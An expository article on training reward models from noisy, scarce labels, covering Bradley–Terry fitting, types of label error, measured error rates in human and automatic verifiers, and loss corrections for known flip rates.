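# Learning a reward function from few and noisy labels

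## How a reward is learned from labels, and what an error in a label is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. For most other tasks, such as answering a medical question well or opening a door with a robot arm, nobody can write a satisfactory formula for it, although people can often tell good behaviour from bad. In reward learning, people, or programs standing in for them, label a sample of behaviour, and a model trained on those labels predicts scores for unlabelled behaviour. Some of the labels are wrong, and there are seldom enough of them because labelling takes time and money.

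### From behaviour to reward

The *policy* is the system being trained. The *true reward* is the score its designer intends a piece of behaviour to get, which nobody observes directly. The *observed label* is what a rater or program records, and it may differ from the true reward. A *reward model* is trained on observed labels to predict the reward of new behaviour.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined these parts in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, for Atari games and simulated robots. The policy acted in its environment, and software cut clips of one to two seconds from the recording. A contractor watched two clips and chose the better one, called a tie, or said the two couldn't be compared, in which case the pair was dropped. The researchers fitted a neural network, the reward model, to these choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained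 the policy on the rewards it predicted. The improved policy then produced new clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, and their feedback covered less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest, so an error in one label could affect the scores of much behaviour that no person saw.

For language models, the behaviour is a written response to a prompt. In the usual design, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model is a language model with an added output that produces a single number, generally read at the end of the response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to human labels. In mathematics and coding, a *verifier*, which is a program or model that marks a response right or wrong, can compare the answer with a known solution.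 For open-ended tasks, an AI judge can assess the response against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, and combine the results into one score. A verifier's mark is often used as the reward without a reward model, in which case its mistakes affect the policy directly.

Labels come in two formats. A pointwise label rates a single response, either as good or bad or on a scale from 1 to 5. A *preference pair* is two responses with a label marking the better one. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that users of a product give pointwise labels through clicks and likes as they use it, whereas someone has to ask them for a comparison. However, Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people can give comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

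### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting pointwise labels is ordinary regression or classification. Preference pairs require a rule that connects two unseen rewards with one visible choice, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), a rater chooses A with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is −log P(chosen ≻ rejected). Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 3.2 and B a reward of 1.0. The difference is 2.2, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 0.90. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.105. If the rater chose B, the loss is 2.3, and the gradient with respect to the reward difference is nine times as large and has the opposite sign. When raters choose A nine times out of ten, these gradients cancel, so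 training settles at a difference of 2.2.

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and the resulting model as a proxy, not an absolute measure.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the reward can be rewritten as a multiple of the log-ratio between the policy's probability for a response and a fixed reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the policy can be trained with the same loss as a reward model, and any label errors enter the loss in the same way.

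### One split vote, three possible causes

If a pair has received 100 labels, 75 for A and 25 for B, Bradley–Terry fits a reward difference of 1.1. At least three situations could have produced that split, and the fitted difference is right in only one of them.

The raters may share one standard and find A only a little better. Their choices then vary from one occasion to the next. The formula already accounts for this, since equal rewards give a probability of one half. Some authors also divide the reward difference by a temperature. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the temperature lowers the share of correct labels for a pair from 90% to 75%. When the raters share a standard, the 25 votes for B show how close the two responses are, and removing them would make the reward model worse.

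Alternatively, A may be clearly better by every rater's own standard, and the 25 votes for B may come from lapses of attention, misread instructions, or a confident tone that hid a false answer. Those votes are then errors in the ordinary sense, and the true difference is larger than 1.1. Nobody could tell which explanation is right from this pair alone, but comparing several pairs can reveal it. Suppose a rater prefers A to B in 90% of labels, and B to C in 90%. Bradley–Terry then implies that A beats C about 99% of the time, because the two reward differences add up. A rater who knows the right order but presses the wrong key one time in ten will choose A over C only 90% of the time, and no set of rewards fits all three percentages.

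Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, simulated both kinds of rater in robotics tasks. Their "stochastic teacher" follows Bradley–Terry and errs mainly on close comparisons. Their "mistaken teacher" flips the correct label with a fixed probability of 10% or 15%, on easy and hard pairs alike. Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for the second kind of error. Because human error does not vanish as the difference between two options grows, they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which makes 5% of labels wrong even on the clearest pair.

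The remaining possibility is that all the raters answered correctly, but three quarters of them want a short answer and one quarter want a detailed one. Splits like this are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes in two datasets of real user requests, where several annotators had judged each pair. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, after the researchers set aside ties and slight preferences. In a sample of these cases, they traced most of the disagreement to taste or to prompts that allowed more than one reading. One prompt asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Mistakes in the responses contributed to the disagreement in a minority of cases. Reward models trained on the data favoured one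 response about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where the raters agreed, even when they were trained on every individual vote and not just the majority.

### Why the true reward is partly a choice

When groups of raters hold different values, each group has its own correct difference between A and B, so no amount of careful labelling can reveal a single one. A reward model fitted to their pooled votes still produces one number. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data on uniformly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of being preferred to the others.

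Their example is an assistant that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant and 20% gain ten, mentioning it is worth 1.2 units per user on average. But each comparison records only which response a user prefers, not by how much, so the pooled comparisons run 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant, and the trained assistant stops mentioning it.

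A designer who pools labels without considering how to combine them is in effect choosing Borda count, but could instead maximise average benefit, protect the worst-off group, or train separate reward models. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is the right tool for choosing among such rules. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise treats pooling judgments as a decision about which interpretations remain visible to the learning system.

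A label is an error only relative to a reward that somebody has chosen to treat as true, and papers on noisy labels often make this choice with little comment. CleanRM illustrates label noise with two acceptable replies, one practical and one empathetic. The paper stipulates that the true preference is for the practical reply, so a rater who values emotional support becomes a source of noise. A company that wants a practical assistant may reasonably make that stipulation, but a correction method built on it will remove the dissenting view along with accidental errors.

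Errors are hard to distinguish from differences of values in practice, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) acknowledges while arguing that datasets should preserve the differences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mixture of rater types behind them; identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. Asking the same person twice helps, since values should be more stable than slips. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give two reasons for caution. First, people asked to rate something they have no view on, such as a routine greeting, will still supply a rating, which reflects neither a close call nor a value. Second, if one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass any test of consistency even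 though they are answering different questions. Fixing this second problem requires a better questionnaire rather than a statistical correction.

### Kinds of error

Once the designer has fixed the true reward, what matters most about errors is what they depend on.

A *random error* does not depend on the content of the example, given the true label. For good-or-bad labels two numbers describe it: the false-positive rate ρ0, the probability that a bad response is marked good, and the false-negative rate ρ1, the probability that a good one is marked bad. When the two are equal, as with a slip of the key, a single flip rate ε suffices. The observed labels then follow

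P(marked good) = ρ0 + J × P(truly good), where J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1.

J is the fraction of the true difference between two styles of answer that remains in the labels. Suppose one style is truly good 80% of the time and another 60%, with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2. Raters will mark them good in 66% and 52% of cases. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, but the better style is still marked good more often, as it is whenever J is positive.

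An *instance-dependent error* has a probability that varies from example to example, so it can reverse the ranking. If the better style is also more technical, so that raters miss 40% of its good answers, its share of good marks falls to 50%, below the worse style's 52%.

A *systematic error* is tied to a property of the response that a policy may learn to trigger or avoid. The standard example is an AI judge that overrates long answers. All systematic errors are instance-dependent, but some instance-dependent errors are not systematic. For example, obscure prompts may raise the error rate in both directions without giving the policy anything to exploit. In a simulation, *ABC-Align* (2026) models a biased AI teacher by adding a fixed unwanted direction to the true reward. Such a teacher gives the same wrong answer every time, so repeated labels do not help.

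Papers don't all use these terms the same way. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses "systematic shift noise" to mean moving a graded label one step up or down with equal probability, regardless of what the response contains. By the definitions above, this is close to random error.

### Why training reproduces the wrong labels

Let ρ(x) be the probability that the label on example x is wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the expected loss of naive training, which treats every label as true, as an average over examples of

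(1 − ρ(x)) × clean loss + ρ(x) × noisy loss.

The clean loss compares the model's prediction with the true label, and the noisy loss compares it with a wrong one. The recorded label is the true one with probability 1 − ρ(x), so the expected loss is (1 − ρ(x)) times the clean loss plus ρ(x) times the noisy loss. This equals the clean loss plus ρ(x) times the gap between the noisy and clean losses. That gap depends on the model's prediction, so label errors raise the expected loss and also change which prediction minimizes it. For a truly good response with ρ(x) = 0.2, the expected loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.8 that the response is good, when it should predict 1.

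The paper concludes that wrong labels dominate training where ρ(x) is high. This requires ρ(x) to be above one half. Below that, minimising the expected loss still puts the prediction on the right side, as in the example just given. The more common danger comes from having a single label per example and a model flexible enough to fit each one separately. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a reward model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 everywhere, the 900 correct labels contribute about 95 to the total loss and the 100 wrong ones about 230. The wrong labels therefore account for about 70% of the loss that further training can remove, and a large network removes it by memorising them. For a preference pair with only one label, the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, so training has no natural stopping point.

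Designers therefore limit how closely the model fits the labels. Christiano and colleagues held out some of the comparisons and penalised large network weights, keeping the loss on the held-out part between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Such limits may not be enough on their own. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in the training portions of three public datasets and left the test portions unchanged. Naive training, which doesn't correct for wrong labels, had the highest test error of all the methods they compared, even though training stopped early once progress stalled. On one dataset its mean squared error was 0.089, against 0.057 for their own method. The flips were artificial and Pan and colleagues were testing their own method, but naive training also did worse than every older correction they tried.

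### Too few labels and wrong labels

Having too few labels is a separate problem from having wrong ones, and it exists even when every label is right. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies this problem in a model where each possible response has its own independent true reward. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, and for any other response the best estimate remains the prior mean, however accurate the labels. Real reward models do better because they generalise from similar responses, but where labels are missing, many reward functions still fit the data equally well, and the model's architecture and chance details of training determine which one is learned. Wrong labels, by contrast, do determine the reward, but they set it to the wrong value.

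Comparing several reward models trained on different subsets of the data can partly show whether an error comes from too few labels or from a systematic error in the labels. The models tend to disagree where labels are scarce, but where the labels are systematically wrong, the models will agree on the same wrong result.

The two defects also make each other worse. Random errors average out when several labels bear on the same question, but this takes more labels. With a flip rate of 20%, 3,000 labels can cover either 3,000 pairs, with a fifth of them labelled wrongly, or 1,000 pairs labelled three times each, with about a tenth of the majority votes wrong. Aouad and colleagues prove that close-call noise of the Bradley–Terry kind need not change how the achievable reward grows with the number of comparisons, though the amount they can guarantee depends on the noise. Their proof assumes independent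 labels, so it does not cover a judge with a fixed bias. Where labels are sparse, a single wrong one may set the reward for a whole region of similar responses, because there are no nearby labels to correct it.

Training the policy then adds a selection effect. The policy moves toward the responses that the reward model scores highest, and some of these score too high because a label was wrong or because no label corrected the score. If the policy is optimized far enough, this leads to overoptimization, where further gains in the learned reward lower the true reward.

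## Where reward errors come from and how common they are

Researchers don't observe the true reward, so they can't count wrong labels directly. Instead, they compare the observed labels with something they trust more, such as a second rater, a model's prediction, a programmed score or a longer list of tests, and count the disagreements. For preference data, published estimates range from 1.4% to 60%, and much of that variation comes from what the labels are compared with.

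### Human raters

Researchers usually check a person's labels by comparing them with another person's. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, quote two agreement rates from AI companies' own papers. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers on about 63%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Estimating the share of wrong labels from these rates takes further assumptions, because raters can disagree over a matter of taste or agree on the same mistake.

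Raters also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and removed the annotators whose answers were least consistent. This changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the mean rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Nobody knows which verdict was right for each of the changed prompts.

Researchers name the causes of human error more readily than they measure how common they are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fatigue, expertise, the design of the labelling interface, and drift in a rater's standards over time. Pan and colleagues' paper on optimal transport adds crowd workers who answer at random because they are not paying attention. Neither work gives a rate for any of these causes, which should produce different patterns of error. An inattentive rater makes random errors on easy and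 hard pairs alike. A rater who lacks expertise errs mostly on difficult material, judging spelling well but a subtly flawed proof badly, and tends to prefer whichever answer sounds more fluent.

If fatigue only makes raters careless, their errors average out over many labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained strain may instead shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing reply over a more accurate one 40% of the time, and exhausted raters choose it 60% of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, the soothing reply wins 50% of comparisons, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't bring that figure closer to 40%. This remains a hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing responses, and preference datasets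 seldom record hours worked, breaks or what the rater had read before.

### When people contradict a programmed reward

In simulated robot tasks, human preferences can be checked against the reward formula already in the simulator. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* for the Adroit pen task, in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen to a target position. People had compared clips from two datasets, one of human demonstrations and one that also includes attempts by a policy trained to imitate those demonstrations. Their choices contradicted the task reward in 60% of cases in the first dataset and 55% in the second.

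Carelessness alone cannot explain a disagreement rate clearly above one half, because a rater who ignored the clips and chose at random would contradict the task reward only about half the time. The higher rate suggests that people were judging by something that partly conflicts with the task reward, such as how steady the hand looked. Yang and colleagues instead interpret it as exceptionally noisy labelling.

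The training results also fit poorly with random flips. If 60% of labels were reversed at random, J would be −0.2 and a policy that followed them would learn to do the task badly. Yet Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two datasets, and an older method, DPPO, scored 76.3 and 75.1. The human labels may have tracked success better than the formula did, or they may have mattered little because Yang and colleagues' settings for this task include a term that makes the policy imitate the recorded actions. Either way, the 60% figure measures how often raters disagreed with the formula, not how often they made mistakes.

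### What an automatic audit of a dataset measures

Few large datasets have a second human label for every example, so auditors use a model to check the labels. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding label errors, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
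| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab's standard method, confident learning, trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It repeats this with different parts held out until every example has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. The library then sets a threshold for each class by averaging the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. For example, if responses labelled good have an average predicted probability of 0.7 of being good, a response labelled bad may be flagged if its predicted probability of being good is 0.8.

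A flag therefore records that a label disagrees with a classifier trained on other labels from the same source. The classifier may be wrong, especially on unusual examples where the rater noticed something it cannot detect. It can also miss errors that raters make consistently, because if they always mark long answers as good, it learns to do the same. A low flag rate, such as UltraFeedback's 6.09%, shows that the labels are predictable, but they would also be predictable if the language model that produced them had a fixed bias.

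The two highest rates probably have another cause, the conversion of comparisons into labels on single responses. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues, and SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, both consist of comparisons, whereas Pan and colleagues' paper concerns reward models that learn from labels on single responses. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 pairs, and the audit counts exactly twice as many samples, which suggests that each response was labeled good if it had won and bad if it had lost. An excellent answer that lost to another excellent answer would then be labeled bad. A classifier that sees one response without its rival cannot predict such labels well, and one that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of them, close to SHP's rate of 47.77%. The paper's appendix does not describe the conversion or the classifier, so it is unclear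 how much of the disagreement comes from wrong labels and how much from information lost in splitting the pairs.

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF comparisons in different random orders. For about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one when averaged across the ten models. In one of these pairs, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. The models had probably learned some of the labeling errors they were trained on, so 25% may underestimate the share of wrong labels.

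To check the reward models' averages, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to label held-out pairs. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels on 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the reward models most strongly opposed the human label, 54.4% of the pairs where the average was near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly supported the human label. Strong disagreement between a label and several models is therefore better evidence of an error than a flag alone, though GPT-4 and the reward models may share some preferences that people lack.

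### Rule-based checkers, tests and model judges

Mathematical answers are usually objectively right or wrong, so verifiers are easier to audit than human taste. The figures that follow come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards.

Rule-based checkers extract the final answer from a response and compare it with a reference. They fail mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, so the false-negative rate ρ1 is 7% to 14%. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers, so ρ1 is 42% to 65%.

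An audit by Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, whereas ρ1 is the share of correct responses that are rejected. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, and a checker rejects every wrong one and 10% of the correct ones. Then ρ1 is 10%, but 80 of the 280 rejections, or 29%, are mistaken. With the same checker, the share of rejections that are mistaken rises as the policy improves.

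Small differences in a checker's settings can greatly change its error rate. Xin gave four configurations of widely used mathematical checkers the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the answers, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9%. Spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of one configuration's failures on input it was supposed to handle. Xin also found a rare false positive, in which a checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

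The reference can also be wrong. In HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, 11% of the problems have wrong reference solutions. Zhu and Kang collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% of them were right. They had been marked wrong because the answer key was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

Model judges cope better with unusual wording, but most of them accept too much. The survey gives error rates in both directions for a few verifiers:

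| Verifier | Bad responses accepted | Good responses rejected | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | Not stated in the survey |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | Not stated in the survey |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | Sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | A panel of stronger models |
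| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | A panel of stronger models |

On MATH-500, J is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model, so the model's marks retain just over half as much of the signal as the checker's. AceMath-7B-RM is an exception to the pattern. Its J is 0.59, and almost all of the shortfall from 1 comes from false negatives. The panel in the last two rows also consists of models, so the table doesn't include mistakes that the judge and the panel share.

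These rates are for ordinary responses, and responses designed to fool the judge succeed much more often. Zhao and colleagues submitted single symbols and empty opening phrases without an answer. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. All three models date from 2024. The study did not find that larger judges were reliably harder to fool.

Programming tests also accept wrong programs, because they check only the cases their writers thought to include. A sorting function that returns its input unchanged passes any test made only of sorted lists. When Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. On MBPP, another set of short problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. Inspection showed that about half of these accepted programs were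 correct and the extended tests had rejected them by mistake, so treating the extended tests as the truth would have roughly doubled the original tests' apparent error.

For larger tasks, Rajan built an attacker that searches for wrong code that still passes the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, and on 18.4% when it had a single attempt. These rates measure how often an attacker can find a wrong answer that passes, not how often an ordinary policy would write one. Rajan also had language models write tests to catch such answers, but 61.9% of those tests made the opposite error and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it examines and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test or a model.

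Even Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended problem. It certifies only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. An audit of five benchmarks found some statements that were vacuous and others that were impossible to prove.

### Step labels that depend on the policy

A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, because the final answer gives little information about which step of a long solution went wrong. This requires a label for each step. Labeling steps by hand is slow and expensive, so many researchers estimate the labels from rollouts. They give a policy the solution up to a given step, have it finish the problem K times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. The step's soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds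 and 0 otherwise.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, point out that both labels depend on what the policy does after the step. A mistaken step looks correct if the policy later repairs the mistake (a false positive), and a correct step looks wrong if the policy makes a mistake later (a false negative).

The arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. If the policy succeeds from a given step with probability p, the hard label is 1 with probability

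1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose a step is labelled correct if at least one of K rollouts from it reaches the right answer. With K = 8, a wrong step from which the policy recovers only 10% of the time is labelled correct 57% of the time, and a correct step from which the policy finishes the problem only 5% of the time is labelled wrong 66% of the time. More rollouts reduce the second error but increase the first, and at K = 32 the rates are 19% and 97%. A soft label, which is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, only gets closer to the policy's success rate from that step, and that rate depends on the policy as well as on whether the step is correct.

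Xie and colleagues used seven models to make the rollouts for hard labels, then compared those labels with human step labels from PRM800K, a dataset of annotated mathematical solutions. Agreement ranged from 61.0% of steps with a general model of 14 billion parameters to 66.5% with a mathematics model about a tenth of its size, so a larger model did not guarantee closer agreement. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect about 20% of PRM800K's labels, so some of the mismatch must come from errors in the human labels.

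Another test used a language model to discard successful rollouts that explicitly corrected the step in question. For the 7-billion-parameter general model, this raised agreement with human labels from 61.0% to as much as 71.0%, so self-correction explains about a quarter of that model's disagreement with the labels.

Whether policy dependence is an error depends on how the true reward is defined. Xie and colleagues hold that a step is right or wrong regardless of which policy continues from it. If the designer instead wants the reward to be the current policy's chance of success from that step, the soft label is correct on average, but it becomes outdated as the policy improves.

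### Simulated raters and real errors

Since real errors are so hard to count, most experiments on noisy labels create their own. The standard recipe for robot tasks comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark in which a program plays the rater. The program knows the task reward, so the experimenter knows which labels are wrong. It scores a clip of H time steps by

R = Σ γ^(H−t) r(t),

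where r(t) is the reward at step t, and it chooses between two clips by the Bradley–Terry formula, with each R multiplied by a constant β. With γ = 1 and a very large β, the program always picks the clip with more reward. Lee and colleagues then alter this perfect teacher in one respect at a time:

- The stochastic teacher has β = 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At β = 0 it would choose at random.
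- The mistaken teacher has a flip rate of 10%.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer when neither clip earns enough reward.
- The tying teacher calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.
- The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9, so a moment ten steps before the end of the clip counts for about a third as much as the last one.

Skips reduce the number of labels and ties make labels softer, but neither produces false ones. The short-sighted teacher makes instance-dependent errors because it misjudges clips that begin well and end badly. Lee and colleagues warned that none of the teachers might match real people exactly and suggested combining them. Later work has often used only the simplest teacher. For instance, Yang and colleagues tested robustness by reversing up to 20% of labels at random.

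Random flips can produce a realistic amount of disagreement between raters. Two raters who each independently reverse 10% of their labels would agree 82% of the time, which is more often than the human raters did. At 20%, they would agree 68% of the time, which is between the agreement rates from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Random flips are less able to reproduce how real errors vary with difficulty. If 20% of labels were flipped at random, a perfect judge would agree with 80% of the labels on both close and clear pairs. In Wang and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with only 54.4% of the labels on pairs that the reward models scored similarly, although GPT-4's own uncertainty explains some of that shortfall. Verifier errors depend on difficulty more clearly. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier working without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses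 to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

Real errors also tend to occur together. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. Kohli estimated that nine leading model judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

The error rate also changes with the policy. The verifier that Zhou and colleagues studied caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, so ρ0 rose from 32% to 83%. They measured this on fixed models, not during training, so it is still unknown how fast the rate changes as a policy learns.

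Random flips therefore imitate slips and inattention fairly well, but most other errors poorly. The type of error used in a test can change which method looks best. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Li, Kethireddy and Das in which errors tied to features of the behaviour badly hurt a leading noise-robust method in some settings, and a method with no explicit correction often did better.

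## Correcting the training loss when the error rate is known

If label errors are random and a designer knows how often they occur, the designer can change the training loss to cancel their average effect without finding out which labels are wrong. However, the corrected loss varies more from one label to the next. The correction is also sometimes unnecessary, since an uncorrected reward model may still rank responses correctly.

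### The backward correction

Take a response that a rater marks good or bad. Let ℓ1 be the ordinary loss if the label is "good" and ℓ0 the ordinary loss if it is "bad". *Backward correction* replaces these with two new losses, L1 and L0, whose average over label errors equals the loss on the true label. A truly good response receives the label "good" with probability 1 − ρ1, and a truly bad one receives it with probability ρ0, so the new losses must satisfy

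(1 − ρ1) L1 + ρ1 L0 = ℓ1

ρ0 L1 + (1 − ρ0) L0 = ℓ0.

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ρ0 and the lower one by ρ1, then subtracting, removes L0. The number left in front of L1 is (1 − ρ0)(1 − ρ1) − ρ0ρ1, which simplifies to J. Removing L1 in the same way gives the other half of the solution:

L1 = ((1 − ρ0) ℓ1 − ρ1 ℓ0) / J

L0 = ((1 − ρ1) ℓ0 − ρ0 ℓ1) / J.

The formula fails only at J = 0, where the labels carry no information. It works even when J is negative, because a rater who is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one who is wrong 20% of the time, provided the designer knows which of the two is labelling.

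For a preference pair with flip rate ε, both rates equal ε and the correction becomes

((1 − ε) × loss on the recorded label − ε × loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2ε).

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this correction for classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) restates the formula and their result that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the true label. *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression Under Label Noise* (2019) extends the correction to graded labels, such as one to five stars, by putting the probability of every possible mislabelling into a matrix and multiplying the list of losses by the matrix's inverse. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes the correction with a separate matrix for each example. The error rate can therefore differ between examples, but the designer has to know it for each one.

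### Negative losses

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a reward model gives the truly better response a probability of 0.74 of winning. The ordinary loss is 0.301 if the label is correct and 1.347 if it is flipped. Averaged over flips, the ordinary loss is 0.510, well above the clean value of 0.301. The correction changes the two losses to

(0.8 × 0.301 − 0.2 × 1.347) / 0.6 = −0.048 for a correct label

(0.8 × 1.347 − 0.2 × 0.301) / 0.6 = 1.696 for a flipped label.

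Their average is 0.8 × (−0.048) + 0.2 × 1.696 = 0.301, as required. The loss on a correct label has to be negative here to offset the large loss on a flipped one.

Negative values can make training unstable. Let z be the reward difference in favour of the response that the label marks as better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a label adds exactly z to the loss, so the corrected loss simplifies to

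ordinary loss − z × ε / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2 the subtracted term is z/3, so the corrected loss has no lower limit. The ordinary loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as z grows. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) show in *Provably Robust DPO* that the weight on the corrected loss's gradient never drops below ε / (1 − 2ε), however well the model already fits the label. At ε = 0.2 and z = 5 that weight is 0.340, about 50 times the ordinary loss's 0.007.

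The number of labels per pair affects whether the reward difference stays finite. For a single pair, the corrected loss falls without limit as the difference grows whenever the share of labels favouring one response exceeds 1 − ε. If A is always truly better and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, ten labels will exceed this threshold, with nine or ten votes for A, about 38% of the time. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the share is always 100%. As with the ordinary loss, only limits on the model, such as weight penalties and early stopping, then keep the reward differences finite. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees likewise assume that the parameters stay within a fixed bound.

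Overstating ε causes the same problem even with unlimited labels. If raters truly prefer A 95% of the time and the flip rate is 10%, A wins 86% of recorded votes. A designer who assumes a flip rate of 20% would correct 86% to 110%, which no reward difference can produce.

*Robust Deep Ordinal Regression Under Label Noise* reports that the corrected versions of its two losses for graded labels are no longer convex, so training can settle in a minimum that isn't the lowest. The Bradley–Terry loss avoids this problem because its correction subtracts a straight line, which leaves it convex in z.

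### The price in variance

The corrected loss on a pair takes one of two values, which lie 1/(1 − 2ε) times as far apart as the ordinary losses. Its variance over label flips is therefore

ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)² × (difference between the two ordinary losses)².

In the example, the ordinary losses differ by 1.046, so the variance is 0.49 and the standard deviation 0.70, more than twice the clean loss that the correction is meant to recover. The factor in front rises steeply as ε approaches one half:

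| Flip rate ε | Variance factor ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² | Labels needed relative to clean data, 1/(1 − 2ε)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 25 |
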